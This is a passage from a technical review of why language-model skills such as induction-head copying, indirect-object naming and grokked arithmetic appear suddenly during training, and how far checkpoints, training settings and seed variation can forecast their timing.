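| 98 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
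| 99.5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 1.00 | over 0.99 | below 0.001 |

A straight line through the losses at times 50 and 90 would reach zero about 20,000 time units later, but the loss actually reaches almost zero within 11. If *b* and *c* are already at 1 when training starts, the equation becomes d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*, and *a* approaches 1 without a plateau.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to test whether real induction circuits behave this way. Throughout training, they held chosen activations (the intermediate values that a network computes) at the values a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest of the circuit. The sudden phase lasted about 200,000 training iterations with nothing clamped, and about 75,000 with the previous-token step clamped. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell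 smoothly from the start.

The researchers concluded from these experiments that three parts of the circuit interact. The first records which token came before each token, the second matches the current token against those records, and the third copies the matched item to the output. Earlier explanations usually left out the copying.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar explanation through theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training can change the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that just three of these produce the induction head. The three correspond closely to the steps that clamping had isolated, and the researchers proved that they always emerge in the same order. Both studies trained tiny attention-only networks on artificial tasks, so they show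 how such a jump can arise but don't prove that it arises this way in a large language model.

The jump also came later when a part was harder to learn, even though the networks and the number of parts stayed the same. More image classes in the training data made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower to learn.

### What the early Pythia checkpoints would have predicted

In public checkpoints of real language models, the skill itself gives little warning before it appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested five Pythia training runs, with models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. It measured each model's copying advantage, which is how many nats better the model predicts random tokens when they repeat.

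At 1.07 billion training tokens, the advantage was 0.022 nats, meaning repetition made the correct token about 2% more probable. At the next checkpoint tested, about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats, meaning repetition made the correct token about 16,000 times more probable. The jump appeared at the same checkpoint in all five runs.

Howe counts the skill as present once the advantage reaches 2 nats. A forecaster at 1.07 billion tokens who assumes that the advantage grows in proportion to training tokens would predict 2 nats at about 97 billion tokens, at least 46 times as many as it actually took. Assuming that the advantage grows linearly with the logarithm of tokens gives an even worse forecast. Even if the entire advantage so far, 0.022 nats, came from the latest doubling of the data, reaching 2 nats would take another 90 doublings. The rest of Pythia's 300-billion-token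 run contains only eight, so the forecast for the finished model would be about 0.2 nats.

The scoring rule cannot explain this jump, because the copying advantage is a difference in log-likelihood, not a pass-fail score. The checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how long the climb took, but it may have taken up to a billion tokens, about 0.3% of the run. More frequent checkpoints might have shown its early part, which would have given a forecaster some notice, though very little compared with the length of the run.

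In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, Howe found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the small early rise in copying and the time of the jump, so a faster rise did not predict an earlier jump. An internal signal did better, since the previous-token head was already forming at 1.07 billion tokens in the Pythia runs.

### Dating the jump from the training settings

The copying curve did not usefully predict when induction heads would appear, but two settings that developers choose before training starts did. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) compared runs with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). The comparison covered 29 runs trained for the study, with models of 50 million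 to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion.

For each run, they measured how strongly the best head attended to the correct token in repeated random sequences. They fitted three straight segments to this curve: a flat start, a steep climb and a plateau. The date they assign to the run is the joint between the flat start and the climb. That comes earlier than an onset defined by a fixed level of skill. The dates followed a simple law:

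*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Here *N* is the number of training tokens at which the climb starts, *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size. The correlation between predicted and observed values was .986. Model size made no detectable difference once the formula included batch size and context size.

Pythia used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. The calculation has four steps:

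- *e*^13.26 is about 574,000.
- 1,024^0.63 is about 78.8.
- 2,048^0.38 is about 18.1.
- Their product is about 820 million tokens, or roughly 390 updates.

We can compare this date with the copying readings and with independent measurements of Pythia 1B. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured induction selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to the correct token divided by its typical attention to other positions.

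| Training tokens | Copying advantage, five smaller Pythia runs (Howe) | Induction selectivity, Pythia 1B (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 billion | – | 0.2 |
| 0.82 billion | *the law's date for the start of the climb* | *the law's date for the start of the climb* |
| 1.07 billion | 0.022 nats | 3.9 |
| 2.1 billion | 9.7 nats | 125 (highest of any head) |
| 6.3 billion | – | 172 |

Except at 2.1 billion tokens, the last column follows the head that ended training as the model's strongest induction head. This head showed no preference for the correct token at 0.54 billion tokens and a weak one at 1.07 billion, so its preference began to rise in the interval the law predicts. The near-zero copying advantage at 1.07 billion is compatible with this, because a head has to attend strongly to the right token before its output changes the model's predictions much. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found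 that copying accuracy improved slightly later than attention did.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pythia models were among the 35 runs used to fit the formula. The researchers also fitted it to only six combinations of batch and context size, to test the effect of seeds. None of these combinations was Pythia's, so those fits provide a fairer check. Their average constants give about 690 million tokens for Pythia's settings, which falls in the same interval between checkpoints.

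The correlation of .986 also overstates the law's accuracy. The number of tokens equals the number of updates times the batch size times the context size, so batch size and context size enter both the predicted and the observed values. Predicting the number of updates is harder. When Aoyama and colleagues withheld a fifth of the runs at a time, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates among the withheld runs. For many of those runs, the fitted set probably included a run with the same batch size and context size but a different model size.

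Even so, the law shows that the amount of text needed to produce this skill varies with the training setup. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 64, the predicted start of the climb is about 16 million tokens, a fiftieth of the figure for Pythia. Making the batch 32 times larger starts the climb after 3.6 times fewer updates but 8.9 times more tokens. A forecaster who saw the jump at 16 million tokens in a small run and expected it at the same point in a large one would have predicted it far too early.

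### Where the law may fail

Results from the OLMo models suggest that batch and context size are not enough to predict when the jump occurs. Aoyama and colleagues expected the earliest public OLMo checkpoints, at about 4 billion tokens, to come after the jump. But when Howe tested a first-generation OLMo model, its copying advantage was only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens and had passed 2 nats by 12 billion. That model processed about 4 million tokens per update. If we treat this as 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law predicts that the climb starts at about 1.3 billion tokens. Copying therefore reached the 2-nat threshold at roughly 6 to 9 times the predicted token count, compared with less than 3 times for Pythia.

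The climb either started much later than predicted or was much slower. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could explain a late start. The law does not include the learning rate, which was the same in all 29 of the researchers' own runs. In Howe's small transformers, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the formation of the previous-token head and the jump. That interval was a roughly constant share of the total time before the jump, so the jump must have come later by a similar factor.

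A slow climb could come from the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how much of the text contained repeated pairs of tokens while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the climb steeper without clearly changing when it started. They also measured repetition in 1,024-token passages from public datasets. When a token recurred, it was followed by the same token as before 54% of the time in the Pile, which Pythia used, but only 30% of the time in Dolma, the dataset built for OLMo. A law that predicts only when the climb starts would miss how such a difference affects when the skill becomes usable.

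The skill never appears if the training text has too little repetition. The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text with controlled repetition. When a recurring token had the same continuation as before only 10% of the time, induction heads did not form, however often tokens recurred. The formula still predicts a time at which they would form in such a run.

The law is also less reliable for long contexts. According to the law, doubling the context size reduces the number of updates before the climb by about a third. But in the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Both results can be right, because a longer context in ordinary text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, while in the minimal task it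 mainly adds wrong items to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that emergence becomes later again at their largest context sizes, and they suggest that their law may hold only until the benefits of a longer context level off.

The timing of this jump thus depended on the learning rate, the data and the architecture, as well as the two settings in the law. A developer planning a run with Pythia's settings could use the law to save extra checkpoints from about update 300 onwards, instead of waiting for the copying score to change. But the researchers could fit the law only because they already had a test for the skill and 35 runs in which it had appeared.

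## The same skill arriving at different times in ten runs

The ability to copy random tokens appeared at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia runs that Howe tested. Five runs and one skill are too few to show how much of the timing is chance. Measuring that requires repeating a run with new seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated training nine times for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten runs per size with the originals. The seed changes the initial weights and the order of the text, while the dataset, batch size and number of training steps stay the same.

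### Dating a skill with one prompt

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these fifty runs to date the arrival of several simple skills. Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string ending in "9", then the same string without its last token.
- **Repetition of a word.** The pieces "atten" and "tion" occur together, and later "atten" comes up again.
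- **Pattern completion.** The model has to continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect objects.** The model has to choose "Mary" in a sentence like the one about Mary, John and the shop.

A run has the skill if the correct token is the most probable of all tokens at the final checkpoint. The onset is when the correct token first becomes the most probable. After step 512 the checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000, so the researchers estimate the onset as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They find the first successful checkpoint by binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This works only if a run keeps a skill once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues report that the runs they tested did, although *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes outlier Pythia runs that had to relearn subject-verb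 agreement after a setback.

On the copying prompt, onset times varied widely even among runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models still answered incorrectly at the end of training, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters answered correctly. Larger models also acquired the skill earlier on average. The other tasks showed the same trends but differed in difficulty. Even small models learned to repeat a word early, but most runs at around 124 million parameters often lacked the indirect-object skill.

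Ten successes in ten runs are limited evidence of reliability, because a true failure rate of one in four would still produce that result about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried more than one copying prompt, only seven of the ten largest models solved them all.

### The answer's probability before the jump

Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token stays very small through the last checkpoint before the model starts getting the prompt right, and is much higher at the next one. If sudden gains came only from pass-fail scoring, that probability should have risen gradually beforehand.

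A line through the early probabilities would stay near zero for the rest of the run. It would give the same forecast for a run that acquires the skill at the next checkpoint, one that acquires it 50,000 steps later and one that never does. The forecast would be right only for the run that never learns, and the forecaster couldn't identify that run from the early probabilities.

This test is incomplete because Baherwani and colleagues report the probability itself, whereas checkpoint forecasts usually extend its logarithm. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a gain of 4.6 nats, which could be a usable trend, but both values look like zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The results rule out extrapolating the raw probability, but the log-probability may already have been rising. Howe's measurements largely rule out an earlier rise for copying random tokens, because they are in nats and still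 showed almost nothing one checkpoint before the jump, but it remains possible for numbered lists and indirect objects.

As with induction heads, the change may also be gradual between two checkpoints, but 1,000 steps are only 0.7% of the run.

### Giving an earlier checkpoint the later attention patterns

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later one and recorded the attention weights. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention weights at a time with the recorded ones. A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, which determine what it copies from each token. The researchers left the value vectors and everything else unchanged.

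After discarding heads that had only shifted their attention towards the first token of the prompt, they ranked the rest by how much forcing the later attention pattern on each head raised the probability of the correct token. Forcing the later patterns on the top 16 heads together restored most of the skill. Using fewer heads restored less, so no single head accounts for the jump. On the copying prompt, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to focusing on particular tokens, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. On the indirect-object prompt, one head had moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

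The earlier checkpoint could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but its attention heads were not yet attending to the right positions. A model can be this close to a skill while still assigning a tiny probability to the correct answer.

The effect may be exaggerated because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on a prompt and then measured their combined effect on that same prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* avoids this problem in its own experiments by selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another with different names and sentence templates. A forecaster also couldn't use the transfer as a warning, since it requires attention patterns from a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet.

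### Why the right attention pattern is hard to find

Researchers don't know in advance which attention pattern a model should learn from ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern, and called it a linear map. The model reads 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each output bit depends on its own set of three input positions, which stay fixed throughout training, and is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1.

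Finding two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer when it is 1. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proves for a similar task that a predictor missing any of the relevant bits can do no better than chance. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for using only some of them.

The loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply each time the model learned another output bit. During one drop, two heads abruptly concentrated their attention on the right positions. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

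Next, the researchers added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head. The model then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits instead of three, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it learned the task in under 1,000.

We can gauge the difficulty by counting the candidate sets of positions for a single output bit.

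| Input bits | Relevant bits | Possible sets | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any number | at most 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | learned |
| 32 | 16 | 601 million | not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

Models with more attention heads learned the task better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads make an early success more likely. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquire skills sooner, but adding layers made the artificial task harder to learn. The relevant positions are also fixed in this task, whereas an induction head has to find the right position from the text's content. The experiment shows that searching for an attention pattern can cause a sudden gain with random timing, but it doesn't show that every jump in a language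 model has this cause.

### Finished runs that fall into two groups

Random onset can explain both the spread in timing and the runs that never acquire a skill. Suppose a run without the skill has the same small chance of acquiring it in every 1,000 steps. About 94% of runs will have the skill by step 143,000 if the average wait is 50,000 steps, but only about 51% will if it is 200,000. If larger models learn faster, their average wait would be shorter, so they would acquire the skill earlier and in more runs, as in the Pythia runs.

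Averaging only the successful runs would hide much of the difference. In the slower case, the runs that succeed before step 143,000 take about 63,000 steps on average, far less than the true average wait of 200,000. These numbers are invented, and real skills may not have a constant chance of arriving, but anyone comparing average onset times has to account for the runs that failed.

If some runs have made the jump and others have not, their final scores should form two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in several tasks. In one, the researchers trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs did well and another did badly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous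 measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, some still scored near 0%, while others scored at least 25%, which is what random guessing would get. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher.

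Most of the split at 10% reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. The log-likelihood of the answers also formed two groups, so the pass-fail score did not create the split. The loss on the training text formed only one group, so a developer could not have used it to tell which copies had learned to answer the questions.

Averaging over seeds would also hide the split. If half the runs score 0% and half score 90%, the average is 45%, which no run scores. As more runs succeed, the average rises smoothly, and extrapolating it predicts how many runs will succeed but not which ones.

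Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show when each run acquired its skill. Some of the models that failed would probably never have acquired it, even with more training. In another experiment, 80 small six-layer models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. Most learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned a shortcut based on word order and scored 0%. A model that has settled on the shortcut may never switch, however long it trains, so a forecaster who sees a score of 0% can't tell whether the skill will arrive late or never.

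### Why induction heads keep better time

This seems to conflict with the finding that batch size and context size largely determine when induction heads form. The fifty Pythia runs share both settings, so the finding predicts that induction heads form at the same point in all of them. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of their own configurations with two more seeds each, and the timing barely changed. Since induction heads do the copying, we might expect the timing of copying to be consistent too.

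Part of the answer is that the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues dated when a single head's attention pattern appeared. Baherwani and colleagues used a copying test, which a model passes only if it gives the correct token a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. A model can raise the correct token from last place among 50,257 to second place and still fail.

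The number of prompts matters too. Within a single 410-million-parameter run, the correct token's probability jumped at different steps for different copying prompts. Yet two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with one or two expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn all at once how to copy but learn separately when to do it. A test with one prompt then shows when the skill appears for that prompt, while averaging over many prompts gives a more regular curve.

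Other measurements from the same collection of runs fit this explanation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, averaging their attention over sentences from ten stories. The heads appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000 at every size, somewhat earlier in the larger models. A single curve based on training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all the runs, even though the heads formed in different places from seed to seed.

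The indirect-object skill gives the most direct comparison because researchers have tested it in both ways. *Copying Before Suppression* scored the choice between two names on many prompts and found an early dip in accuracy. The dip recurred in all nine additional runs at 160 million parameters, with accuracy falling to 27.7% on average. It is thus a regular feature of training, although the top-answer test on a single prompt gives scattered onset times. At the original 160-million-parameter model's lowest point, the wrong name ranked about 15th among all tokens on average and the right name about 29th. A model can therefore learn to prefer the right name long before that name becomes its top answer.

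| Study | What had to change | Test material | Timing across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Attention of the best induction head | Repeated random tokens | Nearly the same |
| Trott | Attention to the previous token | Sentences from ten stories | Nearly the same |
| *Copying Before Suppression* | Preference between two names | Many prompts | Early dip in every run |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Top answer among all tokens | One prompt per task | Widely spread |

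Ordinary benchmarks show the same contrast between totals and single items. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means two runs always agree. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two runs at that level would give the same answer to about 63% of the items. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate but of little use for predicting the answer to any particular item.

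Model size explains some of the remaining difference. On the copying prompt, the runs that never succeeded were all of models with fewer than 160 million parameters, and the smallest Pythia models, with 14 million and 31 million, are below the size range for which Aoyama and colleagues fitted their law. The checkpoints are also too far apart to rule out small seed effects on induction heads. There are none between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so two runs whose induction heads formed several hundred steps apart could look identical.

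### What a run reveals about its own timing

A developer can use the training settings to estimate when a well-studied component will form. Dong claims that a signal from inside the model gives a more precise estimate. With constants fitted to five Pythia models, the predicted onset of induction heads had a median error of about 5% on six other models, or between 4% and 13% depending on how Dong defined the onset. This is one researcher's preprint and needs independent confirmation. Dong also measured a head's attention on repeated random tokens, the kind of measurement that varies little between seeds, so the result doesn't show that anyone can predict when a model will first answer a particular prompt correctly.

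For predicting when a run will acquire a skill, other runs are more informative than the run's own flat curve. If a developer has trained ten models with the same recipe and different seeds, the next run has a 9 in 11 chance of acquiring the skill between the earliest and the latest of the ten, and a 1 in 11 chance of acquiring it before all of them. Developers of very large models rarely have ten such runs. If they use smaller models instead, the Pythia results suggest that the forecast will tend to be too late, since larger models acquired the same skills sooner.

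Even a broad score can be hard to predict partway through a run. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict the final benchmark performance of the 410-million-parameter runs from statistics of their weights. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run, for a reliable prediction.

All the Pythia models in these seed comparisons have fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills are simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more complex skills with the same randomness. Either way, a tester looking for a dangerous skill should use many prompts and look at the first successes as well as the average, because a single prompt may still fail thousands of steps after the model starts succeeding on others.

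## Delayed generalization: from modular arithmetic to language models

In delayed generalization, also called grokking, a model answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new examples of the same task until it has trained for much longer. Unlike the sudden gains discussed so far, this one comes after the model already appears to have mastered the skill. A forecaster can't use the training score to predict when the model will generalize, because the score reaches 100% long before then.

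### The division table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock, so 5 × 20 is 3, and 3 divided by 20 is 5. The model received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions, and the researchers tested it on the other half.

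Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen divisions improved very little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the study's usual batch size of 512, the model had by then gone through its training examples about 110,000 times.

A forecaster who stopped at step 100,000, a tenth of the way through the run, would have seen accuracy near 1% on unseen divisions, the level of random guessing. A line through those scores predicts about 1% for the remaining steps. Answer likelihood usually moves before accuracy does, but here it would have made the forecast worse. The loss on unseen divisions rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall, so a line fitted to that stretch would predict that the loss keeps rising.

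The loss can rise without any change in accuracy because a model that memorizes also becomes confident. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of 4.6 nats. If it instead becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000, its loss rises to 9.2 nats, but its accuracy stays about as poor.

The climb looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but it took up to 900,000 of the million steps, so someone who kept testing would have had plenty of time to notice it. The forecast fails here more because of the long wait before the climb than because of the climb's speed.

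For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the models memorized their training examples but did not generalize within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. A model with perfect training accuracy and chance-level accuracy on new items therefore may or may not generalize later.

### What forms during the plateau

The test scores didn't show whether the model was changing during the wait. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered this question for addition modulo 113 by working out how a trained network computes its answers. The network, a one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with one update per epoch.

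The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, which are positions on a circle.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
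3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

A single value of *k* separates the answers poorly. With *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5.

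Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting performance.

They then applied the same deletions to earlier checkpoints to get two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Memorized answers survive this deletion because they are spread over many frequencies, so excluded loss rises only once the network relies on the five.

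| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network thus developed its method for solving new sums over about 8,000 epochs in which the test loss hardly changed. The jump came only during cleanup, as the network lost its memorized answers. Until then, the memorized part probably still added arbitrary scores on unseen sums, which outweighed the correct ones. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar effect in a much simpler model that can be solved mathematically. Even when that model has nearly learned the useful feature, residual effects of fitting the training data can keep its test accuracy below a given target.

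These measures would not have helped a forecaster during the run. To compute them, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies, which they found in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual procedure for progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Their result does show that a flat test score doesn't mean the model has stopped learning.

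### What sets the length of the delay

Cleanup depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circular method does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward the circular method. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, as in the modulo-113 run, each update shrinks the weights by 0.1%, which alone would halve them in about 690 updates. With a weight decay of 0.1, halving would take about 6,900.

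This reasoning suggests that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) both derive this relationship. In the second paper's experiments with AdamW, a common training algorithm, the weights shrank exponentially as predicted, but at about a quarter of the rate that the theory gives for plain gradient descent.

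*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a weaker dependence, with the time to generalization proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64 and to learning rate to the power −0.50. The difference affects extrapolation from one run to another. If weight decay falls to a tenth, the time to generalization becomes 10 times as long under an inverse law but only 4.4 times as long under this fit.

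Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step division run had none. But Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization in their networks without weight decay or another form of regularization. An experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) may help reconcile these results. It held the overall size of the weights fixed during training, so they could not shrink. The networks still generalized, but the delay grew exponentially with that size. Some runs that seemed never to generalize had only reached their 30,000-step limit first.

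The size of the initial weights also matters. By changing it, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced delayed generalization on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The delay therefore depends on the training setup as much as on the skill. Very small initial weights can cause a different problem. In image classifiers, *The Accuracy Well* found that test accuracy rises early, while the loss hardly changes, then drops and recovers much later.

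The amount of training data has an even stronger effect. Power and colleagues trained on different fractions of a table of permutations of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time to master the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose almost together.

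### Why small models may show no delay

Model size affects the delay because it changes how quickly a model can memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table for each of ten primes from 97 to 139. They defined the delay as the number of epochs between 99% accuracy on the training examples and 98% accuracy on the unseen ones, or zero if the model reached the 98% mark first.

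The smallest models did poorly on both the training and held-out data. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Generalization was delayed in every run only above a certain model size.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. To time memorization alone, they trained the same models on random answers, which have no pattern to discover. The time depended on *f*, the share of the model's storage capacity that the data would fill, at an estimated 0.785 bits per parameter:

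memorization time ≈ 12 × *e*^(11.1 × *f*) epochs

The training set for the prime 113 contains about 43,000 bits by one measure. To memorize it, a model with 110,000 parameters would need half its capacity and about 3,100 epochs, while a model with 550,000 parameters would need a tenth of its capacity and about 37 epochs. Above some size, memorization is therefore faster than generalization, and the model fits its training examples first.

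Across the ten primes, the model size at which the two times crossed predicted the size at which every run began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The actual size was typically about a third smaller than the predicted one. Curves fitted to those primes implied that for primes above about 168, no model size would show a delay in every run. Tests found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes tested at 197 and 199.

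These delays are much shorter than the one in the million-step run. Song and Ye looked for sizes at which all ten seeds were late, so they report the shortest delay among the seeds. In the 24 settings they repeated as a check, this shortest delay was between 0 and 16 epochs. For the prime 139, 16 epochs are about 300 updates, which would fall between two checkpoints of a Pythia run.

The measured delay also depends on how training accuracy is scored. It was scored with dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network, while accuracy on unseen examples was scored with dropout off. When the answers were random, scoring training accuracy without dropout made the measured memorization times 2 to 14 times shorter. Some runs with no measured delay might therefore have shown one if training accuracy had also been scored without dropout.

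The evidence on model size is also inconsistent. The time to generalize fell roughly in proportion to model size in Song and Ye's runs, whereas *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that larger models did not generalize sooner. Song and Ye add that quantitative predictions must be recalibrated for each training setup. A developer could use their approach to assess whether a delay is likely, but could not use their constants to predict how long it would last.

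### Searching for the delay in a 7-billion-parameter model

Language-model pretraining has no fixed training set to master, because the model trains on most of its text about once. It also has no natural division into seen and unseen items, because the model never trains directly on the tests that researchers care about. Both features define grokking in arithmetic, so anyone looking for delayed generalization in language models has to construct substitutes for them.

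In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), the researchers took 10,000 samples from the pretraining data and 10,000 test items.

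The researchers replaced training accuracy with the loss on the pretraining samples. A sample counted as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions and then ran the benchmarks. In each domain, benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized enough samples. Mathematics and code needed many more samples than the other two domains.

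Li and colleagues grouped pretraining samples by when the model memorized them, and test items by when it began to answer them correctly every time. They then paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematical pairs they show, test accuracy jumped after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer in pairs with later memorization. They call this local grokking because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

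The jumps in these pairs are weak evidence, because the grouping itself produces them. An item's date is the first checkpoint from which the model always answers it correctly, so the model must have been wrong at the checkpoint just before. A group of items with the same date therefore goes from 0% to 100% at that date, even if the domain as a whole improves gradually. The delay between the two dates could still be informative, depending on how well the pairing matches test items to the text that helped the model solve them.

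The word "memorized" is also doubtful, because a model that has learned from similar text can have a low, stable loss on a passage it has not yet read. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have counted it as generalization. In that case, the delay is between two kinds of generalization, first predicting familiar kinds of text and later answering questions.

They also looked for internal changes after the loss had levelled off. During training, similar samples passed through increasingly similar sequences of experts. In the four domains, the difference between these sequences had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy. For training loss, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. These correlations use at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy began its lasting rise. Any quantity that moved steadily over that period would correlate strongly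 with accuracy, so the result doesn't show that changes in routing would have predicted the rise.

### Five grammar rules in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning each checkpoint makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining. They also point out that Li and colleagues had no held-out set. Muckatira and colleagues test the pretrained checkpoints directly and build a substitute for the held-out set.

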